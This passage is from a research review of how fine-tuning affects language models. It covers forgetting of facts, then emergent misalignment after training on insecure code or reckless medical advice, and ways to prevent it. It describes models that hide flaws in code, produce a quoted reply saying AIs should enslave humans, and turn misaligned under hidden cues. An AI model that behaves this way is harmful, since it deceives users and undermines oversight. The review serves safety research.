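They considered three explanations for the main decline. The model might learn to answer even when it doesn't know, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To compare these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name.

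After fine-tuning on a million realistic names for invented places, the model's accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell no more than 4 points at any scale. If the model had simply run out of room for new facts, accuracy should have fallen in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues also tested partly random names at 10,000 facts. The model forgot more when its internal representation of the invented places had been more similar to that of real cities before fine-tuning. Across four increasing levels of similarity, accuracy fell 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

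They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which one training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

learning rate × match with the new answer × overlap between the new and old subjects

If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" for Milan also rises, because the two names have similar representations. Each change is small, but they add up. For a given overlap, the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many facts disturb an old one about ten times as much. The model gets the old fact wrong once a competing answer scores higher than the correct one. Facts whose correct answer scores only slightly higher than its competitors should therefore be lost first, and accuracy on maybe known facts did fall further, from 64 to 43 percent. Kaplan and colleagues present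 the theory as qualitative, able to predict which facts suffer more but not by how much.

The experiment does not fully rule out a learned habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess whenever a name looks like an unfamiliar place and to treat random identifiers differently. Such a habit would also weaken gradually as names became less realistic.

In a further test, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, then penalised the KL divergence of its outputs from that version's while it learned the new facts. It still learned 93 percent of the new facts, and its accuracy on other known facts ended at 91 percent, compared with 78 percent without the penalty. Penalising the overall movement of the weights instead gave an accuracy of only 81 percent. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting follows changes in outputs more closely than changes in weights.

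### Lost facts, hidden facts and guessing

A model may still store a fact that it gets wrong. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes the general point that measuring accuracy once during training cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or is only hidden. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may damage a model's ability to retrieve a fact without erasing the fact itself.

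One way to check whether a model has kept old facts is to retrain it briefly on some of them and test it on the others. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on one task and then a second. At each checkpoint they retrained a copy for one epoch on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the second task recovered to nearly 100 percent accuracy, and copies from its end still reached 96 percent. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept most of them.

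Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found something similar with invented biographies. They first taught the model some of the biographies in continued pretraining, so they knew which facts were new to it. When all the training facts of one kind, such as university majors, were new, the model's accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. The model also gave less weight to the person's name in the question when answering. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of that weight and accuracy, even though the test facts were not among them. This suggests that retrieval was impaired, and that the order of the training data matters as well as the length of training.

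Guessing is a separate problem, because it concerns questions the model could never answer. Accuracy does not measure it, since "I don't know" and an invented answer both count as wrong. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". After 50 epochs, the model answered 55.6 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. It therefore gave false answers to about 21 percent of all questions, compared with 61 percent after ordinary training. Its correct answers fell only from 39 to 34 percent of all questions. Changing the labels removed both the new facts and the practice in answering without knowing, so the experiment does not show which caused the false answers.

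*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) provides more direct evidence on guessing. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a model produced fewer answers admitting ignorance. Yet a simple classifier could still use the model's internal activations to identify questions outside the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning had impaired the model's expression of uncertainty more than the internal signal of it. The result does not explain why the model expressed uncertainty less often, because a classifier can find information that the model does not use.

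Together, these experiments make it unlikely that learning new facts erases old ones wholesale. New facts seem mainly to make similar old ones harder to retrieve, and training a model to answer every question also makes it more likely to guess. The evidence is stronger for interference between facts as the reason models lose correct answers to well-known questions, because a greater willingness to answer would not by itself cause those errors.

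### Ordinary instruction data

Most of this evidence comes from one-line questions and from models that are small or several generations old. Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model. Kaplan and Dang each ran their main experiments on models with 1.5 billion parameters, and Kaplan also checked models of up to 8 billion and Dang models of up to 32 billion. The results do not show how often a current model would make such errors in long answers or with access to a source.

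Kaplan and colleagues tested a setting closer to normal use by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. The model's accuracy on 229 well-known facts was 82.1 percent before training, 86.9 percent after three epochs and 79.5 percent after five. The damage was modest, since the final score was 17 questions below the peak and only six below the starting point. But another model rated the quality of its general answers highest after four epochs, when factual accuracy had already dropped to 80.3 percent. A developer who chose the checkpoint by answer quality would therefore have lost the gain in factual accuracy.

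## Insecure code and the onset of broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues first described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026). After they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to write insecure code, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers disagree about when during fine-tuning this begins. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually begins after the model has mostly learned to write insecure code, so they call the affected models overtrained. One of the original researchers describes misalignment as rising gradually from very early in fine-tuning.

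### The original finding

The training data are 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contains a security flaw and does not mention it. The user writes like a beginner and asks for something simple. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Evans gives the example of the fine-tuned model being asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs and replying that AIs are superior and should enslave humans.

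After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80 percent of the time and gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20 percent of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news summary of the journal version. The original model gave no bad answers. The 20 percent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the better estimate of how often the model would misbehave on another question of this kind.

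Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment. The same was true of models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Unlike a third comparison model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, the insecure-code model still refused most of them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice about health, law and cars. Using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers produced it too, though supervised fine-tuning did so in far fewer steps.

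### Gradual growth and the comparison with grokking

Evans shows that the probability of writing insecure code and the probability of misaligned answers both rise gradually during training. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models is visible very early. It appears even earlier in base models, which have had only pretraining, though Evans says he does not know how robust this result is.

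His explanation is that a helpful assistant would rarely hide a flaw in a beginner's code, while a malicious one might do so often. Each training step therefore makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The training task requires malice only in response to coding requests, but nothing in the data rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activations they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original model, the loss on their sets of incorrect advice fell, even though they had not changed any weights. Training on such data therefore favours strengthening this direction from the first step. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises related work arguing that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than one limited to the task. If so, training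 could keep favouring the broad solution even after the model writes flawed code almost every time.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues compared broad misalignment with grokking. In grokking, a small network first fits its training examples and begins to solve new ones only after many more steps on the same examples. Broad misalignment might likewise appear some time after the model has learned the narrow task, and Schreiber and Goldstein say their results fit that order.

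The comparison is loose in other respects. Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times, but Schreiber and Goldstein's models were trained on each example only once. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), networks learning modular addition grokked only with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) or a similar constraint. Schreiber and Goldstein do not test whether misalignment also requires one.

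In the grokking research, some internal measures rose fairly smoothly before the visible jump, which suggests how a gradual rise could look like a late onset. Suppose the probability of a misaligned answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and then 0.1 at four equally spaced checkpoints. This is a straight line on the logarithmic scale that Evans uses for some of his curves. A researcher who samples 720 answers at each checkpoint would expect about 0, 1, 7 and 72 misaligned ones, and might conclude that the behaviour began near the end.

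### Thirteen models and their secure twins

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. On the original eight questions, 7.5 percent of the answers from their insecure-code GPT-4o were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent for a counterpart trained on secure code. This confirms the effect, but at well under half the original rate. The table gives some of their other GPT-4o results in percent, where higher scores mean better behaviour.

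| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| 240 sentence completions | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The size of the drop on TruthfulQA depends on the baseline. The insecure-code model scored 19.5 points below its secure-code twin but 12.0 points below the original model, because training on secure code raised the twin's score by 7.5 points.

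Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model with LoRA for one epoch of 43 steps, using two random seeds, which fix choices such as the order of the examples. They then compared the twins' average scores (out of 10) on the 240 sentence completions and counted a model as consistently misaligned if the gap was statistically significant with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard. Three other models had a significant gap with one seed, and seven had none, although one of these seven, Llama-3.1-8B, has a sentence-completion result for only one seed.

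The figure of two in twelve depends partly on the significance threshold. Qwen3-235B qualified with gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. Llama-3.1-70B had gaps of 0.99 and 2.06 but did not qualify, because the smaller gap had a p-value of 0.051, just above the limit of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the twins were equally aligned.) DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had gaps of 1.34 and 2.29, and again the smaller one was not significant. A larger test could therefore have found more affected models. It might also have removed some, since only six of the seven significant results remain significant after correcting for the 23 tests.

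Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models. The correlation relies heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size of 200 billion is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects, or differences between model families, could produce the correlation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports the idea that large models are susceptible, since training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

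But any size threshold must depend on the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment in a model with only 14 billion parameters by training it on risky financial advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). However, initial alignment did not predict the gap between the twins (−0.15). Better-aligned models seem to lose more from any code training, with the insecure content adding a roughly constant amount to the loss.

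### Checkpoints before the gap appears

To find out when the gap appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein compared the twins at each checkpoint. They worked backwards from the end of training and called the first checkpoint without a significant gap "safe". They also measured how much of the task the model had learned by then:

task learned = (initial code security − current code security) / (initial code security − final code security)

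If the code-security score falls from 80 to 20 over the whole run and is 24 at a checkpoint, the model has learned 56/60, or 93 percent, of the task by that checkpoint. The table covers the seven runs that ended with a significant gap.

| Model | Seed | Final gap | Last safe step | Task learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0 |
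| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2 |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task by the last safe checkpoint, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest case. With seed 100, its gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By then, the model already wrote insecure code almost as often as it did at the end of fine-tuning.

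OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not do this for GPT-4o. Instead they trained it at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap fell by 76.5 percent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its task performance. The size of the original gap is uncertain, because the sentence-completion scores in the GPT-4o table differ by 13.4 points out of 100, or 1.34 on a ten-point scale, rather than 2.38. Schreiber and Goldstein do not explain the discrepancy.

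The slower run is useful evidence because it changes the size of the updates while keeping the length of training the same. GPT-4o learned nearly the whole task with a small fraction of the default learning rate, so the default rate probably moved the weights much further than the task required. This suggests that the total movement of the weights matters more than the number of steps.

### Whether the models were overtrained

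Schreiber and Goldstein use "overtrained" to mean that training continued after the model had learned the task. The word often suggests too many passes through the same data, as in the eight-epoch runs on company tasks, but these runs repeated no examples. Their definition fits some runs better than others. Qwen3-235B with seed 200 had learned only 75 percent of the task at its last safe checkpoint, so its misalignment may have begun while it was still learning to write insecure code.

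They also describe the misalignment as emerging "late in training", but for DeepSeek-V3.1 it emerged less than a fifth of the way through the run. Only three of the seven safe checkpoints come after step 24. The onset is late mainly relative to the task score, and a developer could not derive a fixed number of steps from these results.

A model can also keep learning after its task score has levelled off. Once it writes insecure code nearly every time, further training can still raise the probability it assigns to the exact wording of the training answers, which lowers the loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run with an equal or lower loss but clearly better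 alignment. The apparent advantages shrank as they sampled more answers, so they found no good evidence of such a run.

Their result is consistent with the safe checkpoints, because it uses the loss to measure learning, while Schreiber and Goldstein use the security of the code. Financial advice is also closer to the test questions than code is. But their result suggests that, in the later steps, the model may have continued to fit its training data better while becoming more misaligned.

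The label "safe", like "overtrained", needs careful interpretation, because a checkpoint can pass either when the gap is small or when the scores are too noisy to reveal it. With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B ended training with a gap of 0.99 and the whole run counts as free of misalignment, while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 counts as misaligned. Working backwards through the checkpoints also risks labelling a late one safe because it passed by luck, even if several earlier ones failed.

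A checkpoint that matches its secure twin may still be harmful. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.1's secure twin gave misaligned completions 22 percent of the time without being prompted towards harm.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether stopping early prevents misalignment or only hides it. They gave the models hostile system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's text. When told to be evil, the stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned completions 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for its secure twin and 74 percent for the fully trained model. With 240 completions per model, the difference between the stopped model and the twin is about two standard errors. When the prompts mentioned secure or insecure code, the stopped model was misaligned less often than the twin (36 to 45 percent against 60 to 64).

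The stopped Qwen3-235B did much worse. Under hostile prompts, 43 to 48 percent of its completions were misaligned, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 percent for the secure twin. Only the stopped DeepSeek relapsed at a rate comparable to that of secure-code models, although Schreiber and Goldstein's main discussion says this of stopped models in general. In the appendix, they conclude that stopping Qwen early had suppressed the misalignment without preventing it.

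A harmless prompt can reveal hidden misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o for one epoch on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0 percent when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

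Dubiński and colleagues also retested training in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues had found almost no misalignment after this training, but in the retest GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training prompts. Although none of these experiments used models stopped early, they show that a model can pass the usual questions after learning a misaligned response to particular contexts. A checkpoint that passes 240 neutral prompts could therefore still give misaligned answers in such contexts.

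### Truthfulness and two patterns of learning

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the open models on TruthfulQA at each checkpoint. Insecure code made them significantly less truthful than their twins in 13 runs, compared with seven runs that showed an effect on the sentence completions. Only five runs showed both effects, so a developer who monitors only one of these tests can miss a decline on the other.

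The loss of truthfulness also followed task progress more closely, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.07 for the sentence completions. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours similar to the training task change first. Hiding a flaw in code is a kind of deception, so it is closer to giving a false answer than to threatening someone.

They use these results to describe two patterns. In "Solve-Then-Generalize" learning, the model first learns the narrow task, and the wider change comes only with further training. In "Generalize-First" learning, the model learns something broad, such as being deceptive, and writes insecure code as one instance of it. Stopping early can help only with the first pattern, because in the second the model never learns the task without the wider change.

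Schreiber and Goldstein assign 11 of the 13 runs to the first pattern. At the last safe checkpoint, these models had learned an average of 99 percent of the task. But in two of the runs the last safe checkpoint was step 40, three steps before the end, and in three more it was step 36. A decline that becomes significant only in the last few steps may be a small effect that has just crossed the threshold. The evidence from DeepSeek-V3.1 is again more convincing, because its last safe checkpoints were steps 12 and 8.

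The other two runs had no useful stopping point. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 was significantly less truthful than its twin from soon after step 3, when it had learned 5.9 percent of the task. Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 was last safe at step 12, when it had learned none of the task.

With their other seeds, however, both models followed the first pattern and had safe checkpoints at steps 20 and 32. The pattern can therefore differ between runs of the same model. It can also differ between tests of the same run, since DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 was safe on the sentence completions until step 36. Schreiber and Goldstein treat the patterns as ends of a spectrum and leave open what determines which one occurs.

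Wang and colleagues found a similar order when they varied the share of insecure code in the training data instead of the length of training. As the share rose, the model began to write vulnerable code slightly before it gave broadly misaligned answers. The delay seems to depend a great deal on the training subject, however. With reckless medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no delay between learning the task and misalignment on the sentence completions.

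### Sudden changes in weights and in behaviour

Some researchers describe the onset of misalignment as a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported one in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They used LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible rank, where the matrix added to a layer is the product of one column and one row of numbers. This lets researchers track training as the movement of a single vector.

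According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that summarises their result, the model learned the direction for misalignment over a short span of training steps, and the change appeared both in the trained weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling. Scaling probably means multiplying the added matrix by a constant to strengthen its effect. If so, that part of the evidence comes from an altered model, and the model as trained may have changed more gradually.

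Rao and colleagues explain how to detect such a turn. For the vector v at step t, they calculate

turn = cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses. For example, if it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the two differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

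They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during training on risky financial advice and found a spike near step 200, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change with it. When they then trained the model on safe advice and on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that such turns are not a reliable sign of misalignment.

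Rao and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. They compare turns from the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from a run with larger LoRA matrices, and they tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, which makes a short jump hard to locate. The result casts doubt on the phase transition as a general signature but does not show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own models.

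A turn in the weights may not cause a jump in behaviour, and behaviour can appear to jump because of how researchers score it. Rao and colleagues count a reasonably coherent answer as misaligned if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls from 60 to 50, 40 and then 30. The share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1 percent to 2, 16 and then 50 percent, which looks abrupt even though the average fell by the same amount each time.

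Schreiber and Goldstein used average scores, so a threshold of this kind cannot explain the sharp change in DeepSeek-V3.1 after step 8. That change is the best evidence in these experiments that behaviour itself can change quickly, but it comes from one model, and Evans reports a gradual rise in GPT-4o.

Sudden recovery can be misleading too. In Rao and colleagues' first runs, training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, returning to risky advice made the model misaligned again.

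Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, separated the change in a model's answers into aspects such as style, persona and alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment made up about 3 percent of the total change and declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. They also write that alignment declined at 97 percent of training, but this figure may be a confusion with the 3 percent share.

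Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, the size of the gradient at each training step. Their results support the view that alignment changes late. But if alignment is such a small part of what changes, a measure of the whole output, such as KL divergence, will mostly reflect the new style and may give little sign of when misalignment begins.

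## Harmful medical advice and the limits of stopping early

Most of the models affected by insecure code had nearly learned the task before they became misaligned on unrelated questions, so a developer could stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained their 12 open models on reckless medical advice, where stopping early was of little use. All 12, including one with only 4 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned on the 240 sentence completions, compared with 7 of 23 runs on insecure code.

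### When the medical models changed

The table lists each model's last safe checkpoint on the sentence completions and on TruthfulQA. Loss progress is the share of the run's total drop in training loss that had occurred by that checkpoint.

| Model | Completions, last safe step | Loss progress (%) | TruthfulQA, last safe step | Loss progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 51.1 | 20 | 92.4 |
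| Qwen3-30B-Base | 1 | 4.4 | no decline | |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 4 | 51.9 | no decline | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3 | 49.2 | no decline | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 52.6 | 4 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | none | | none | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 5.4 | 32 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30.9 | no decline | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 19.5 | 32 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 24.6 | 40 | 100.0 |
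| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 72.4 | 4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 62.2 | no decline | |

The 11 models with a safe checkpoint had made an average of 38.6 percent of their loss progress on the completions by that checkpoint, and none had reached 90 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein compare this with the 93 percent they found for insecure code, but the two figures measure different things. They scored the security of what the model wrote for code, but used the training loss for medical advice. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 over a run, a model at 1.6 has made 40 percent of the progress, yet it may already give reckless advice in nearly every answer.

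Their figures for truthfulness after code training suggest that progress is lower when measured by loss. Average progress at the last safe checkpoint is 99 percent in the main results but 79 percent in a later passage, which may describe the same runs measured by loss.

Comparing training steps is fairer, and by that measure misalignment did begin sooner with medical advice. The last safe checkpoint came at steps 1 to 4, compared with steps 8 to 36 for insecure code. In the six models whose last safe checkpoint was step 4, misalignment may have begun as late as step 8, since most of the paper's later checkpoints fall on multiples of four. Models with only pretraining tended to change first, which fits Evans's remark that the effect appears earlier in base models.

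Seven models also became less truthful, but Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping early would have avoided this in "4 of 6 cases". The missing model is almost certainly DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. It has no safe checkpoint, and therefore no loss progress to include in the average, and they seem to have dropped it from the count as well. Stopping early would not have helped this model, so the result should be 4 of 7. Some models also declined early, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B last safe at step 4.

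Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that some models may be prone to untruthfulness whatever the training subject, because 10 of the 12 models had the same result after code training as after medical training. That count holds for only one of the two random seeds used in the code runs. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct are counted as unaffected, but both became less truthful after code training with the other seed. If a decline with either seed counts, only 8 of the 12 models had the same result for both subjects.

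One proposed use of early stopping is to produce a model that writes convincing bad advice for testing medical students but stays truthful when it grades their answers. Judging by TruthfulQA, four of the models could be stopped at a point where they would do both. But all four had failed the sentence completions by then, so a model used this way would still be misaligned, even though it was truthful.

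### Closeness to the test questions

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the early onset to the similarity between the training data and the test prompts. Thirty of their prompts concern human safety and welfare, for example "When human safety conflicts with efficiency, I should". Reckless medical advice teaches a model almost directly to complete that sentence badly, while insecure code is only indirectly related to it. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code but a misalignment rate of about 42 percent after training it on medical data.

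The explanation is plausible, but one of the paper's results does not fit it well. Bad medical advice consists largely of false statements, so truthfulness should also be close to the training data. Yet truthfulness declined later than alignment in most of the affected models, and in five models it did not decline at all. Without a separate measure of closeness, it is easy to conclude afterwards that whatever changed first was closest to the training data.

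Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide such a measure in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt was from the average representation of the training data before the harmful fine-tuning. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers after the fine-tuning. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order of the prompts perfectly.

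Zhang and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a possible mechanism. The more a test prompt's representation overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar the directions in which fine-tuning shifted them. In a middle layer, the overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3 percent for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26 percent. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they do not show that overlap causes misaligned answers, because the study measured internal activations here and not answers.

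The similarity between the medical training data and some test questions also makes the scores harder to interpret. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives bad advice on a safety question, a judge may count the answer as broad misalignment, even though the model is only doing what it was trained to do. This could affect the scores for the 240 completions. If a model scored 8 points lower (out of 10) on the 30 safety prompts and the same as before on the other 210, its average would fall by 1.0, close to the gap of 1.02 with which Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned in the code runs. Schreiber and Goldstein do not report the medical results by category, so readers can't tell how broad the change was. In the code runs, they excluded some samples from the scores for containing code, but they mention no similar filter for medical advice.

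Other evidence suggests that this explains only part of the effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues, which include what the model would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world. None of them is a request for medical advice, though a model could answer "I feel bored" with some. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 19.75 percent of the time, compared with 4.01 percent after training on insecure code. Each question accounts for 12.5 percent of the answers, so the misaligned answers after medical training must have come from at least two questions.

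The objection is stronger for financial data. One of the eight questions is how to make a quick buck, and a model that replies with a risky investment tip is doing the task it was trained on. Researchers who train on risky financial advice could report the results for this question separately.

### Hallucination and malice

Several traits can change in the same run, and developers could use one that changes early as a warning. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for such a trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They trained the model with LoRA on 9,986 medical or 7,444 mathematical examples, each in a normal, a mildly flawed and a strongly flawed version. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each checkpoint's answers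 from 0 to 100 for hallucination, malice and coherence.

In the medical runs, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malice between steps 14 and 16. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Park and colleagues report that hallucination preceded malice by about 18 to 22 checkpoints.

Hallucination's reported lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints over malice does not fit the other figures. At two steps per checkpoint, hallucination would have started to rise 36 to 44 steps before malice, but malice began to rise by step 16. The lead may refer to the peaks, which are at checkpoints 10 to 30 for hallucination and 15 to 40 for malice in the slides, but these ranges do not clearly give that gap either. The evidence therefore supports the order of the two traits better than the distance between them.

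Schreiber and Goldstein found nearly the reverse in their medical runs, where truthfulness usually declined after alignment. The results could both be right because the tests differ. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, while Park and colleagues measured how readily the model makes things up, which is close to what a model learns from flawed medical data. A trait can also seem to change first because its test is more sensitive.

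Hallucination was a poor warning of malice in mathematics. It rose above 60, but malice stayed below 0.75, so a developer who stopped at the first rise in hallucination would have ended a run in which no malice followed. Park and colleagues did not try stopping early, and they studied only one model and two harmful traits. They suggest, but have not tested, that hallucination comes first because pretraining text already contains many false claims, while malice requires undoing safety training.

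### Training loss and altered schedules

Zhang and colleagues looked for a learning-rate schedule that would make early stopping unnecessary by producing a model that had learned the same data but was better aligned. They tried 29 schedules, some with cosine decay (with or without restarts) and some with cyclical rates. They compared each run with those that had a higher training loss, and recorded the largest advantage in alignment score.

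The largest advantage in harmlessness was 15.7 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful requests, but only 2.1 on the full set of 320. On ordinary user questions, it fell from 18.8 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200, so the larger figures were probably due to chance.

Training loss predicted alignment well on the 320 harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.84, and accounted for 71 percent of the variation between runs. On the 200 ordinary questions, the correlation was 0.51, and training loss accounted for only 26 percent of the variation. The rest could be noise, since the runs differed so little.

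The 29 schedules were also less varied than their number suggests. Cyclic runs with the same learning rate had almost identical loss curves, and the cosine runs converged towards the end. If all the schedules led to much the same weights, the search had little chance of finding a better-aligned model. For the one model and one dataset tested, changing how the learning rate varied within a run of about 300 steps did not help.

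The failed search does not rule out early stopping, because a model stopped early has a higher loss than the finished one. But the link between loss and alignment conflicts with the idea that misalignment comes only from training for too long. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss, with no clear threshold below which a model was safe. If each halving of the loss lowers alignment by about the same number of points, stopping earlier reduces the damage but does not prevent it. That pattern resembles the medical runs more than the code runs. For closely related data, then, stopping early mainly means deciding how much of the task to give up.

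When fine-tuned at 0.03 times the default learning rate, GPT-4o kept almost all of its task score with much less misalignment. If Zhang and colleagues' result holds here, this run should also have ended with a higher training loss, but Schreiber and Goldstein do not report the loss.

### Blocking internal features

Some researchers have tried to prevent misalignment without cutting training short. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise a small number of internal features that control misaligned behaviour. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into tens of thousands of components, few of which are active at once.

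The method starts with a copy of the model that fine-tuning has already made misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu look for features that differ between this copy and the original, then test them by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations or subtracting it. A useful feature must make the original model misaligned when they push it one way, and make the misaligned copy behave better when they push it the other way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they chose 20 features in the 20th of 32 layers. They then fine-tuned the original model with an extra term in the loss:

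total loss = SFT loss + λ · Σ max(0, d)²

Here d is how far a feature has moved in the harmful direction from its value in the original model. The penalty squares d, averages the result over answer tokens, and multiplies it by λ, which sets the penalty's strength. A feature that moves by 0.2 in the harmful direction therefore adds 0.04 · λ. Movement in the other direction and changes elsewhere in the model add nothing.

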